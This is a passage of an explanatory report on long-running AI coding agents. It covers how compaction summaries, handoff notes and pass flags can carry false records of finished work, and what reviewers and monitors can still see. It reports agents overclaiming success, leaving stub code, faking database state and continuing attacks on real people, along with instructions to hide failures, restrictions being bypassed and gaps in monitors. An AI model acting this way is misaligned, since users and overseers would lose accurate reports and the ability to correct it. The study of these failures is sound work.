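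For the experiments, Järviniemi and colleagues replaced the misleading words with neutral ones. They then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, such as statements that the project's owner was a real person and that the agent was on the real internet. Ten models continued from these summaries for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the tool results, so nothing reached the real internet. Each model ran 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 2,250 runs.

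In 42% of the runs, the model completed, attempted or prepared a further harmful action against the owner. In the others, it typically left the earlier action in place. Similarly, an agent that inherits a shortcut could leave it in the code for the user to discover, without adding to it.

Accurate summaries did not reliably change what Mythos 5 did. It continued the attack in every observed run, even when the summary included all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. But when they asked it directly, with enough clarifications in the summary, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its actions during a task therefore did not reliably predict what it would say about them.

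With fewer clarifications, Mythos 5 often answered that the owner was simulated, but its reasons didn't support that conclusion. In 90% of its responses, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the owner's project, although many human developers use such assistants. All the invalid reasons the researchers found, in every model, favored the conclusion that the owner was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the wish to complete the task influenced the reasoning, which they call "motivated reasoning". If agents reason about shortcuts in the same way, their errors will tend to favor the conclusion that a step was acceptable or the work was complete, and a faithful summary of their reasoning will have the same bias.

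The reasoning often didn't mention harm either. Among runs in which a model continued the attack, 11% to 57%, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. This is an extreme form of misconduct in a cybersecurity test, and Järviniemi and colleagues provide no evidence that the results extend to other kinds of work.

### Whether newer models are more candid

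Newer models behave better in some of these tests, but it's unclear whether they also report their shortcuts more honestly. In the experiments that resumed the Mythos 5 attack, Claude Opus 5.5 never continued it. Järviniemi and colleagues think the improvement may be partly because the model is more aware that it could be in an alignment test, since models that suspected this generally did not attack.

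Anthropic's assessment of the earlier Claude Opus 5 found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. It also found a "surprising number" of cases where the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The second finding matters more for summaries. If an agent is only guessing but writes "the bug is in the date parser", a compactor that reads only that message will record the guess as a finding.

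OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Those flags cover many kinds of severe misbehavior, so the figure doesn't measure overclaiming. OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there.

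A fall in visible admissions can mean that the agent takes fewer shortcuts or that it admits fewer of them. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found that the model was more aware of being tested. As quoted by Transformer, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment either way. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* also objects that, although the rate of misbehavior was 55.4% for Sol and 0% for Astra in a test modeled on a security incident, the improvement was only two- to threefold in more realistic work settings.

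### Which model writes the summary, and what it can read

Whether a caveat can reach the summary depends on where the agent wrote it and whether the compactor receives the private reasoning.

| Where the agent mentioned the shortcut | Compactor that receives the reasoning | Compactor that receives only messages, actions and results |
|---|---|---|
| In a message to the user | Can copy the caveat | Can copy the caveat |
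| Only in its private reasoning | Can copy the caveat | Has to infer the shortcut from the agent's actions |
| Nowhere | Has to infer the shortcut from the agent's actions | Has to infer the shortcut from the agent's actions |

The middle row covers Sol's behavior on the impossible machine-learning tasks. Removing old reasoning before the summary, as one of the OpenCode experiments did, would leave the compactor with the same incomplete account that Sol gave the user. The actions could still reveal the cheating, but the compactor would have to analyze them, and its usual instructions are to record progress.

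If the agent's own model writes the summary and still has its reasoning, it has the information it needs to report a shortcut. But the results for Sol and Mythos Preview show that a model can write an admission in its reasoning and leave it out of its output. UK AISI measured this for messages to users. An agent might be more candid in a summary, because the next instance needs an accurate account to continue the work and the summary may be the only place to put it. However, OpenAI has reported instances asking others to conceal evidence, so agents are not always candid with other instances either.

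A separate model used as the compactor has no stake in whether the task counts as complete. UK AISI's tests of Sol suggest that another model can recognize misconduct far more reliably from an agent's reasoning than from its actions alone. But the models in those tests were looking for misconduct, which an ordinary compaction prompt doesn't ask for, so a developer who switches to a separate compactor without changing the prompt may gain little. If the developer chooses a cheaper model, the agent may also do worse, as two of the three agents did in the OpenCode experiments.

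A separate compactor can also adopt the agent's mistaken view of the task. If the history repeatedly calls a real person a "persona", the compactor may use the word too. To correct the mistake, it would have to weigh the evidence for the label, just as the continuing agent would have to.

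## Progress files and handoff notes in multi-session projects

In projects that span many sessions, agents often pass on their work in handoff notes. No compactor rewrites these notes, so any false entry was written by an agent and stays until somebody corrects it. In published accounts of such projects, developers describe agents that marked untested features as finished. Some developers found the error only when they used the program themselves.

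### Anthropic's feature list

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes Claude Opus 4.5 trying to build a copy of the claude.ai website over many context windows. Given only a short prompt and compaction, the model failed in two ways. First, it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Second, later in a project, a new instance would see that earlier sessions had made progress and "declare the job done".

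Anthropic's solution uses an initializer session followed by many coding sessions, which differ only in their first prompt. The initializer writes:

- a script that starts the program;
- a progress log;
- a first entry in git, the software that keeps a history of changes to the project's files;
- a feature list, which for the claude.ai copy had over 200 entries, each with test steps and a `passes` flag set to false.

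In each coding session, the agent reads the log, the git history and the feature list, and checks that the program's basic functions still work. It then builds one feature, tests it, sets its flag to true, and updates the log and the git history.

The list shows a new instance how many features remain, which gives it a reason to continue. But it replaces one judgment about the whole project with 200 smaller ones, and Anthropic found that Claude got some of those wrong too. Without explicit prompting, Claude tended to mark features as complete without testing them properly. It ran unit tests or sent requests directly to the server, and sometimes missed that the feature didn't work for someone using the website.

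According to Anthropic, Claude performed dramatically better when it had tools to test the site in a browser, as a person would. It still could not detect some faults. For example, it could not see the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs. Anthropic gives no count of wrongly marked features before or after the change.

Anthropic also instructed the coding sessions to change only the flag and told them that removing or editing tests was unacceptable. It stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because Claude was less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. These measures protect the requirements, but the session that did the work still decides whether it passed.

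### What a pass flag leaves out

The invoicing program might have a feature list like this one:

```json
[
  {
    "description": "User can create an invoice in dollars",
    "steps": ["Enter 100 dollars", "Verify the invoice is saved"],
    "passes": true
  },
  {
    "description": "Invoice shows its total in euros at the live rate",
    "steps": ["Open an invoice for 100 dollars",
              "Verify a euro total appears",
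              "Verify the total matches the rate service"],
    "passes": true
  },
  {
    "description": "Monthly revenue report shows totals in euros",
    "steps": ["Open the report",
              "Verify the total equals the sum of the invoices"],
    "passes": false
  }
]
```

The second flag is essentially false, because the agent that set it saw 92 euros on the screen but could not complete the last step without an access key.

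A `true` flag means that a session carried out every step and got the expected result. It does not record which steps the session actually ran, on which version of the code, or what the program displayed. A `false` flag gives just as little detail, since it covers features that are missing, half-built or broken, but a wrong `false` does less harm. It leads a later session to waste time retesting a finished feature, whereas a wrong `true` takes an unfinished feature out of the queue.

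The list has an advantage over a free-text summary because its description still includes "at the live rate", so anyone who compares it with `return 0.92` can see the problem. This works only if the initializer included the user's condition when it expanded the request into features.

A session that may edit only the flag also cannot add a caveat beside it, such as "fixed rate until we have a key". It has to put the caveat in the progress log or a git commit message. Anthropic's example session lists only the first line of each of the 20 most recent commit messages, so it would miss a caveat further down a message or in an older one.

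The false flag could then affect the following sessions like this:

| Session | What the session finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Euro totals pass; the revenue report is next | Builds the report on `get_rate()`. The report equals the sum of the invoices because both use 0.92, so the session sets the third flag to `true` |
| 6 | Both euro features pass | Adds an export for the accountant that uses the same function, and marks it as passing |
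| Last | Every feature passes | Reports that the project is finished |

The last session declares the job done too early, which the list was supposed to prevent, and now the list supports its claim.

Re-testing old features can interrupt this. A prompt template by Swanson (2026), which follows Anthropic's pattern, tells each new session to re-test one or two passing features before it starts new work. A tool supplies up to three passing features at random. If the session finds a fault, it must set the feature's flag back to `false`.

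Suppose the euro feature is the 45th of 200 to pass, each session re-tests two passing features at random, and each session completes one more. The chance that *k* sessions in a row all miss the euro feature is

(44 × 43) / ((44 + *k*)(43 + *k*)).

The chance that no session has re-tested the feature is 50% after 18 sessions and about 5% after 155, when all 200 features have passed. Some session would probably re-test it eventually, but by then many other features might depend on it. The template also asks sessions to prefer the features most central to the program, so a minor one could wait longer. A re-test reveals the fault only if the session carries out the step that the original session skipped.

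The template handles a missing access key better. A session may skip a feature that needs the key, which moves it to the end of the queue with its flag still `false`, but must record the obstacle in the progress log. For emails, however, the template lets the program print them to the terminal instead of sending them. A password-reset feature can then pass even though the program has never sent an email. This workaround is legitimate, but the flag is the same as it would be if email worked.

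*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues for handing work over in files because conversation summaries accumulate losses and distortions, whereas files give each session "the same ground truth". Code and saved test output can serve as ground truth, but a pass flag is a model's judgment.

A handoff note can include more of the evidence in a few lines. The sample note in *Handoff Debt* separates recorded facts, such as the changed files and the last test command and its result, from the previous agent's account, which includes its remaining uncertainty. In the invoicing example, the recorded facts could show that the last command ran only the unit test, even if the agent had written "done" in its account.

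### Agents that grade their own work

A session that sets its own pass flags is grading its own work, which agents tend to do too generously. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026) reports that agents confidently praise their own output even when a person can see that it is mediocre. He works at Anthropic and built on its earlier harness.

He also describes "context anxiety", in which a model wraps up its work too early because it believes its context is nearly full. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that compaction alone was not enough, so the earlier harness used fresh instances with handoff files instead. A model in this state would write its handoff note when it is most likely to call the work finished. Opus 4.5 had largely stopped doing this, so Rajasekaran went back to one continuous session with compaction.

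His harness divides the work among three agents. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator builds the program, and an evaluator uses the running program as a person would. Before each stretch of work, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on what counts as done. One of these agreements had 27 criteria. If any of the evaluator's scores falls below a threshold, the work goes back to the generator with a list of faults.

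Rajasekaran gave a single agent and the full harness, both running on Opus 4.5, the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a commentary on his post, lists the times and costs.

| | Single agent | Three-agent harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Could he play a game? | No. Characters appeared but did not respond to the controls | Yes, with some faults in the physics and level design |

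Rajasekaran had to look in the code to find the fault in the single agent's program because nothing on the screen showed where it was. But he ran each version only once and judged the results himself. The harness also had a planner, 18 times as long to work and 22 times the budget, so the comparison does not show how much the evaluator contributed.

The first versions of the evaluator were too lenient. Rajasekaran watched it find real problems, then decide they were unimportant and approve the work. Someone who saw only the approval would not know about the problems. Over several rounds, he looked for cases where its judgment differed from his and revised its prompt. He thinks it is easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

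When Opus 4.6 came out, he simplified the harness so that the evaluator checked the work only after the generator had finished building. Building a music production program with the new harness took about four hours and $124. In its first review, the evaluator found that several core features were only for display. For example, users couldn't drag audio clips along the timeline. In the second review, it found that audio recording was "still stub-only (button toggles but no mic capture)".

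A stub is a placeholder function that does little or nothing. A session that tested recording by pressing the button might well have marked the feature as passing. The evaluator had the specification and the running program, and had not helped write the code. It still missed bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly, and Rajasekaran thinks using an evaluator is worth the cost only for tasks the generator can't do reliably alone.

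### False goals in a game-playing agent

A second model may help less if it works from the same faulty record. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report describes an agent that played Pokémon Blue for hundreds of hours. Every 100 turns, the harness replaced the agent's recent actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. The agent also kept a list of goals. Every 25 turns, another instance of Gemini read the same context, criticized the agent's play and tried to point out false beliefs.

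The report calls the most serious failure "context poisoning". False statements about the game entered several parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary, and often took "a very long time to undo". The agent then pursued impossible or irrelevant goals. In one case, it planned to enter and leave a house, hoping that a guard blocking the way would move.

The agent received a screenshot and some data from the game's memory at every turn, so it had current information. According to the report, these beliefs persisted because they appeared in so many places. In the invoicing project, "conversion works" could similarly appear in the progress log, the feature list, the git history and the tests, and a session that corrected it in one place would leave it in the others.

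*Gemini 2.5* lists the critic's advice, along with the agent's goals, among the causes of such fixations. Rajasekaran's evaluator had a better chance of finding errors because it tested the program itself. The Gemini report gives no figures for how often context poisoning occurred or how long it lasted, and the false beliefs it describes were mistakes about a game, not shortcuts.

### Stubs and failed jobs that developers found later

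In *I built the same MVP twice*, Leonhardt found two stubs in work that an agent had recorded as complete. He had built the first usable version of a note-taking program twice from the same specification. For one build, he spent about a day supervising Claude Code and Codex task by task. For the other, he let Droid, an agent from the company Factory, work alone for about four hours until its budget ran out.

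Droid wrote 154 testable requirements before it started, grouped them into milestones, and closed each milestone once the work met its requirements. The milestone for editing tools passed all 38 of its checks, although two core functions were stubs. The file-editing function ignored the requested changes and returned the original text with a success message, and the search function always returned an empty list.

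None of Droid's 339 tests caught this, because they ran on a separate version of the file storage in which both functions worked. Droid had already closed another milestone and started a fourth when the money ran out. Leonhardt points out that a larger budget might have completed the last milestone but would not automatically have reopened the faulty one. He doesn't suggest Droid meant to deceive him, and describes its work as extremely systematic.

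In *The Feature That Has Never Worked*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes asking Claude to find the coordinates of every venue for an app he is developing for live-music fans. The job looked finished, but in a later session, while investigating why the app had not marked a concert as live, he discovered that 204 of 684 scheduled shows had no coordinates. The app skipped these shows without reporting an error. The concert he was investigating did have coordinates, so he found the fault partly by luck.

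That evening, Claude broke a project rule by changing the concert's status to "live" directly in the app's database. The database then held the same status a working feature would have set, and the concert could no longer be used to test the repair. A later session that inspected the database would have found no sign of the problem, so environment state can also give a false impression of finished work.

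Meiklejohn also required a safeguard in code after each failure. Claude instead recorded a promise, "I will verify queries against real data before committing", in the table of safeguards. Until he objected, the table listed a safeguard that did not exist.

Meiklejohn's log contained 64 incidents. Of these, 31 involved untested work and 13 involved failures that the software or the agent had hidden, with some overlap. In a later post, *Babysitting the Agent* (2026), he counted 22 incidents one week and 34 the next. In both weeks, the most common problem was that the agent claimed something worked when it didn't.

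Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, describes a more successful project at Anthropic. Over a few days, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a program that predicts the properties of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. Claude could check its results against CLASS, an established program that does the same calculation. The progress file had a place for known limitations and failed approaches, so Claude could record caveats there.

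Even so, Claude tested the program for a while with only one set of input values. A log entry like "agrees with CLASS" from that period could have been accurate for those values and misleading for the rest. The final program still does not match CLASS closely enough in every regime. Mishra-Sharma also recommends a loop that asks the agent whether it has really finished each time it claims to be done, because the agent will often admit that it hasn't. This helps with work the agent knows is incomplete, but the agent still decides whether the work is finished.

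Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar behavior, observed outside the AI companies. It reports first-hand observations of agents overselling their work, omitting problems and claiming to have finished when they clearly had not, mostly on large tasks whose results are hard to check automatically.

These accounts show that false records of finished work occur and can last for several sessions, but not how often this happens. Meiklejohn counted failures but not successful tasks, so his log gives no failure rate. Nobody ran the same projects without session boundaries for comparison, and a single uninterrupted session might also have produced Leonhardt's stubs.

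These accounts can overstate problems, because developers seldom write about an uneventful week, and understate them, because developers can't write about a stub that nobody found. The writers also judged their own projects. Anthropic sells the models that its harnesses run, and Leonhardt's product uses the supervised approach that did better in his comparison. None of the accounts describes anything like the attempts OpenAI reported to METR, in which a model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence.

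### Counting false claims

In *Scrouting* (2026), one coding agent examines a software project and passes the task to another, which fixes the bug. The handoff usually includes a test that is supposed to reproduce the bug. A test that does so fails on the original code, so the system runs each test on that code before the second agent sees the first agent's claim.

Of 266 handoffs, 249 claimed to reproduce the bug:

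| Result when the system ran the test | Handoffs | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| The test failed, as claimed | 50 | 20% |
| The test passed, so the claim was false | 174 | 70% |
| The test did not run properly, for example because a file was missing | 25 | 10% |

9% of the claims were genuine when the system forced the first agent to hand over, compared with 22% when the agent did so spontaneously. On an earlier, easier set of tasks, 32% were genuine.

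These claims were about bugs, not finished work, and an agent can write a faulty test by mistake. Still, most of the bug claims in this set of handoffs were false. The system could easily detect the false ones because each claim came with a command to run, which a bare pass flag doesn't have.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies the false claims in agents' reports to users. Of these claims, 235 (69%) overstate success. The largest group of overstatements, 110 claims, describes unfinished work as complete. In another 56, the agent concluded that a feature worked because of an intermediate result, such as a successful build. These figures cover only false claims, so they don't show how often an agent's report is false.

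In one of the cases, a claim matched the code but was still wrong. The user wanted a program to leave certain sessions out of a list, and the agent reported that the program now filtered them out. The agent had added the filter, the tests passed, and a reviewer who opened the file would have found the filter as reported. But the program could reach that step without first obtaining the identifiers of the sessions to exclude, in which case the filter removed nothing.

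*Multi-step SWE* (2026), in which agents repeatedly built on their own code, finds that failing agents typically stopped early and reported success. Few failures came from running out of time, and passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long. Deadline pressure is therefore not needed to explain premature claims of completion.

Agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In the successful runs, they were more likely to compare their work with something independent of their own expectations. One task involved DWARF, a format for debugging information in compiled programs. A successful run compared two versions of the format for the same programs. This check exposes an error that Claude Fable 5.1 left in place in a failed run.

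## What a later reviewer can see

A reviewer can find a shortcut only if it left a trace in a record that the reviewer has and reads. A long run can leave six kinds of record: the final report, the last summary, the handoff notes, the code with its version history, the full trajectory, and the agent's private reasoning. Compaction always changes what the agent receives next, but whether it also changes what a reviewer can read depends on the harness, the model provider and what the developer saved.

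### Traces of the fixed exchange rate

| Record | What the invoicing shortcut leaves in it | What compaction does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | Nothing; it ends "All tests pass" | Leaves the text alone, but the agent writing the report may have had only a summary to work from |
| Last summary | "Currency conversion works", perhaps with a skipped test | Creates it, and puts it in place of the previous summary |
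| Handoff notes | The full caveat on day one, none by the end of day two | Nothing, though a later session can overwrite the file |
| Code and version history | `return 0.92` and a skipped test | Nothing |
| Full trajectory | The user's rule, the rejected call and the day-one note | Removes them from the agent's view; the record survives if the developer keeps it |
| Private reasoning | Possibly a plain admission | The same, but most reviewers can't read the original text anyway |

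The user is most likely to read the final report, which the last instance can get wrong even when it writes in good faith. One remaining clue is that the user asked for euro totals "using live rates", but the report mentions only euro totals, not live rates. A user who compares the report with the original request phrase by phrase might ask about the difference.

A single summary shows what the agent had to work from at one point. A series of summaries is much more useful because a reviewer can compare them to see at which boundary "live-rate test skipped" disappeared. Handoff notes allow the same comparison if each session commits its version to git.

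Code shows what the program does, but not whether the user allowed it. Version history preserves only committed work, and agents sometimes overwrite changes before anyone commits them. OpenAI tested whether agents avoid overwriting user changes that they were supposed to leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 out of 1, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88.

A reviewer could reconstruct the whole story only from the full trajectory.

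### Lost to the agent or lost to everyone

The developer still has a copy of the full history after compaction. Anthropic clears old tool results on its servers just before the prompt reaches Claude, and the developer's application keeps the unmodified conversation.

The copy disappears when the developer's software stops storing it. Once a conversation contains one of Anthropic's summaries, the server ignores everything before it. Anthropic therefore lets developers keep sending the old messages or drop them, and the agent's next step is the same either way. OpenAI suggests dropping the items before the latest compaction to keep requests small and reduce delays. A developer can log those items before dropping them, but the agent runs just as well without the log, so the developer may not notice it is missing until a reviewer asks for it.

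The model provider may not have a copy either. Some organizations have a zero-data-retention arrangement with Anthropic, under which the company does not keep data sent through its compaction feature after returning the response. OpenAI's compaction can also be used under such arrangements. For these customers, who may include those with the most sensitive work, the developer's log could be the only record of what the agent did before compaction.

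Even an otherwise complete log can omit the point where compaction took place. A reviewer needs that point to work out whether the user's rule was still in the agent's context when it used a fixed rate on day three. The Agent Client Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to programs such as code editors. According to *session compaction*, a proposal to extend it, the protocol has no entry for compaction, so agents leave it out, record it in their own formats, or mention it in an ordinary message. The proposal would mark each compaction at its place in the session. The text of the summary would remain optional, because some agents expose only start and finish signals or an encrypted result.

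### Readable and encrypted summaries

Anthropic and OpenAI differ in what they return after a compaction. Anthropic's version that runs at a token threshold returns the summary as ordinary text in a block of the response. A developer can save it, and a reviewer can compare it with the history line by line. Anthropic's newer version compacts when the developer asks. Its overview describes a summary that Claude writes on the server, but doesn't specify whether the developer can read it.

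When OpenAI compacts a conversation, it returns an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning". Some of the history stays readable alongside that item. The sample response in OpenAI's developer reference page *Compact conversation* has the user's message in plain text and the rest encrypted. In the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a developer quotes a more specific passage from OpenAI's documentation, which says that compaction keeps all the user's messages word for word and replaces the agent's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with one encrypted item. OpenAI's current guide says only that the compacted version can include some earlier items.

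If the user's messages do survive, the two designs have opposite strengths for somebody reviewing the invoicing project.

| What the reviewer wants to know | From a readable summary | From an encrypted item with the user's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user forbid fixed rates? | Only if the compactor included the rule | Yes, in the user's own words |
| Did the caveat survive the boundary? | Yes, by reading the summary | No way to tell |
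| Did the compactor turn "skipped" into "passed"? | Yes, by comparing the summary with the saved history | No way to tell |
| Did the rate service reject the call? | Only from the saved history | Only from the saved history |

If the compaction item is encrypted but the history was saved, a reviewer can still discover the fixed rate. But the reviewer can't tell whether the agent working on day three received the caveat and ignored it or never received it. A better compactor would help only if the caveat never reached the agent. The reviewer could ask the agent what it remembers, but UK AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge their cheating when asked.

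Some of the best evidence about compaction exists because researchers could read the summaries. OpenAI, for example, found summaries containing instructions for the next instance to hide failures. A customer who receives only the encrypted item can't run the same check on the agents they deploy.

Encryption also has an advantage, because the encrypted item can include private reasoning that the company would not show customers. It may therefore pass on a doubt that the agent never mentioned in its messages. The agent would then know more than it would from a readable summary, though the reviewer would know less.

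Developers can avoid the encrypted item by choosing to have a model write an ordinary summary instead. But the recommended setting in UK AISI's Inspect uses the provider's own compaction when available, which is encrypted for OpenAI's models.

### Reasoning that reviewers receive as a summary

An agent's private reasoning may contain the only admission of a shortcut, as it did when Sol called its own strategies cheating. Customers of the large AI companies usually can't read the raw reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting returns it for Claude, and that developers get either a summary or an empty field, depending on the setting. The empty field is the default on Claude Opus 4.7 and the Claude 5 models. A log made with that default shows that Claude reasoned before an action but not what the reasoning was.

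A different model summarizes the reasoning, and according to Anthropic the summary preserves the key ideas. Reviewers therefore read reasoning that has gone through a kind of compaction, even if the run never filled its context window. The summarizer might keep "The service needs a key, so I'll hard-code the rate for now" as a key idea or drop it as a passing detail. In Kwon's tests, models under tight word limits often turned doubtful claims into plain ones, which is a reason not to rely on the summary.

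Alongside the summary or empty field, the log contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the developer sends back with each request so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes two restrictions that the company placed on this copy, mainly to stop others from training their own models on Claude's reasoning. Both restrictions also affect people who investigate agents.

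- On four recent models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. If an outside auditor replays a log from a separate account, Anthropic's service drops the reasoning and continues without an error message. The replayed agent then has less to go on than the original did.
- On some models, the service rejects a request if anything before the reasoning has changed, unless the developer agrees to continue without that reasoning. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 this applies to every account, and for four other models to accounts created since the end of August 2026.

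The second restriction limits the kind of experiment Chu ran on small open models, in which he replaced a false sentence in a summary and checked whether the agent still misbehaved. On the affected Claude models, an experimenter who edits one sentence of the history loses all the reasoning after it, so a change in the agent's behavior could be due to the edit or to the missing reasoning.

Outside investigators sometimes get more access by agreement with the company. UK AISI, for example, had Sol's full reasoning. The users whose projects contain the shortcuts have the least access.

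### Monitors that read only the reasoning

Reading the raw reasoning would not always be enough. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor that read only Sol's reasoning missed final answers that presented unverified work as complete, because the reasoning by itself often looked innocent.

The deception is in the difference between what the agent reasoned and what it wrote, so a monitor needs both records. For example, the day-one agent in the invoicing project could have reasoned "the service rejected the call; I'll use 0.92 and tell the user" and then written "Currency conversion done, tests pass".

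| What the monitor reads | What it would find |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | An honest plan to disclose a problem |
| Final answer only | An ordinary claim of success |
| Reasoning and final answer | A promised disclosure that never came |
| Tool results and final answer | A rejected call and a claim that conversion works |

The evidence in the last row matters because it doesn't depend on what the agent wrote in private. Clearing old tool results from a log to save space would remove this evidence.

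Reading an agent's reasoning still helps reviewers detect other kinds of misconduct, such as the sabotage in UK AISI's tests of Sol. It seems to help most when the agent thinks through the misconduct in its reasoning, and least when the misconduct consists of leaving a sentence out of the answer.

Reasoning may also become less informative with newer models. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does, so a reviewer learns less from finding no admission of a shortcut in Astra's reasoning than from finding none in Sol's.

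### From single actions to whole trajectories

OpenAI changed how it monitors agents after problems with a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited, monitored trial of the model among its staff. The model behaved in ways that existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, changed the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited use.

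A finished product can be a poor guide to how an agent made it. OpenAI asked a model to find a faster way to train a small language model for a public competition, and to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. The competition's instructions ask for results on GitHub, which is public. The model followed those instructions instead, getting round restrictions on outside access to do so. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other competitors had already adopted the method, and several later records credit it. Anyone reading the submission would have seen a sound and useful contribution. Posting it was a violation only because of the user's instruction, which appeared in the trajectory but not in the submission.

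In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. It wrote openly, in its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was working around a security check. But OpenAI's controls judged each action separately, and each step could look acceptable by itself. If the context had filled up soon afterwards, a summary might have recorded only that the model had found useful reference solutions.

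OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. When it trained the model to remember them, the model stayed within its instructions for longer. OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't explain whether the models forgot rules that were still in their context or lost them when the context was compacted. Reinserting the rules after every compaction would restore lost rules, while training might help with both problems.

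The new monitor checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a user's limit or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model continues. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions, including the actions taken and any interventions by the monitor.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI:

1. picked a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved;
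2. rebuilt the environments in which it had been working;
3. let the model run again with the new safeguards in place;
4. checked which misaligned actions the safeguards caught.

The safeguards caught "considerably more" than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity, but it gives no counts. The model did not always repeat the original misbehavior, partly by chance and partly because the rebuilt environments were imperfect. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the test shows little about how well they would catch new kinds of misbehavior.

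In one of the monitor's misses, the model tried to end every running process it had permission to end, and failed only because the command timed out. If that counts as low severity, a hard-coded exchange rate of 0.92 with a confident report would probably rank lower still. The monitor also checks for agents that cross a limit. It might flag a violation of "Don't use fixed rates" if it reads the rule and the code together, but an agent that skips a test and reports success may not have crossed any limit the user stated.

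A monitor that runs alongside the agent has an advantage over a later reviewer because it can read the rejected call before any compaction. Its alerts also form a record that the agent didn't write. But a run of several weeks will exceed the monitor's context window too. OpenAI doesn't explain how the monitor handles this. If it relies on summaries, it could lose a caveat in the same way as the agent.

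### More transcripts than people can read

Even if all the records are preserved, someone has to read them. A history of 800,000 tokens is roughly 600,000 words, which would take a person about 40 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, together. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the incident with far better access than most reviewers have (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

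Each transcript was extremely long, so the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". Much of what they learned therefore came from other models' accounts of the transcripts. They used about $400,000 in computing credits, or around $300 per transcript, although some of this paid for experiments.

The investigators report that the model that sorted the agents' messages was especially unreliable at telling two kinds of misconduct apart, so they merged the two categories. For a while they misread a recurring term as the name of a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data. OpenAI had supplied a fuller set of transcripts after the investigators pointed out gaps in an earlier one. Agents in the incident had also looked into altering the records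 of their own runs.

A reviewer who relies on a model's account of a trajectory faces some of the same risks as an agent that relies on a summary, because the model can leave out a caveat or reword it. But the reviewer can check any important claim against the original transcript, which is still available, and knows the question before the model starts reading. A model told to "find every place where the agent did something other than what the user asked" in the invoicing history has a much easier task than the compactor, which had to summarize that history on day two, before it was clear what somebody would want to know on day three.

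## Methods for checking or improving the record, and how they tested

A reviewer can recover a lost caveat by reading the full trajectory, but only after the run. Several research groups try to improve what the agent carries from one context to the next while it is still working. They check the summary before the agent relies on it, delete old material instead of summarizing it, or train the model that writes the summary. The tests of these methods measure whether agents finish their tasks, and some also grade the summaries, but none measures how often the record still discloses a shortcut. How well the methods would preserve those disclosures has to be judged from how they work.

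### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

An agent normally stops while the compactor writes a summary. *Slipstream* describes software that lets the agent keep working from its full history while the compactor summarizes that history in the background. Before the summary is ready, the agent takes an average of 2.1 more steps in web research and 3.7 in bug fixing. A judge, by default the same model as the agent but with its own prompt, uses those steps to see what the agent needed from its history, then checks whether the summary would have provided it.

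The judge reads only the summary and the new steps, and gives two scores from 0 to 10:

- plan alignment, which is high if the agent's steps pursue items that the summary lists as open;
- information preservation, which is high if the facts that the agent used in those steps appear in the summary.

Slipstream rejects the summary if the average of the two scores is below 7. It then repairs the summary using the judge's explanation and the new steps, and returns to ordinary compaction if the repair fails. The judge rejected 1.0% to 3.5% of summaries in web research and 5.4% to 8.5% in bug fixing. The agent also keeps the new steps word for word, whether or not the summary needed repair.

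The researchers tested two models on BrowseComp, a set of research questions that take many web searches, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They compared Slipstream with ordinary compaction at three token thresholds for each model and task set, and Slipstream had the higher success rate in all twelve comparisons. The largest gain was from 22.0% to 30.8% in bug fixing. The smallest was from 52.0% to 53.3% in web research, or two questions if the set had 150, as the percentages suggest. Tasks also took 11% to 40% less time with Slipstream.

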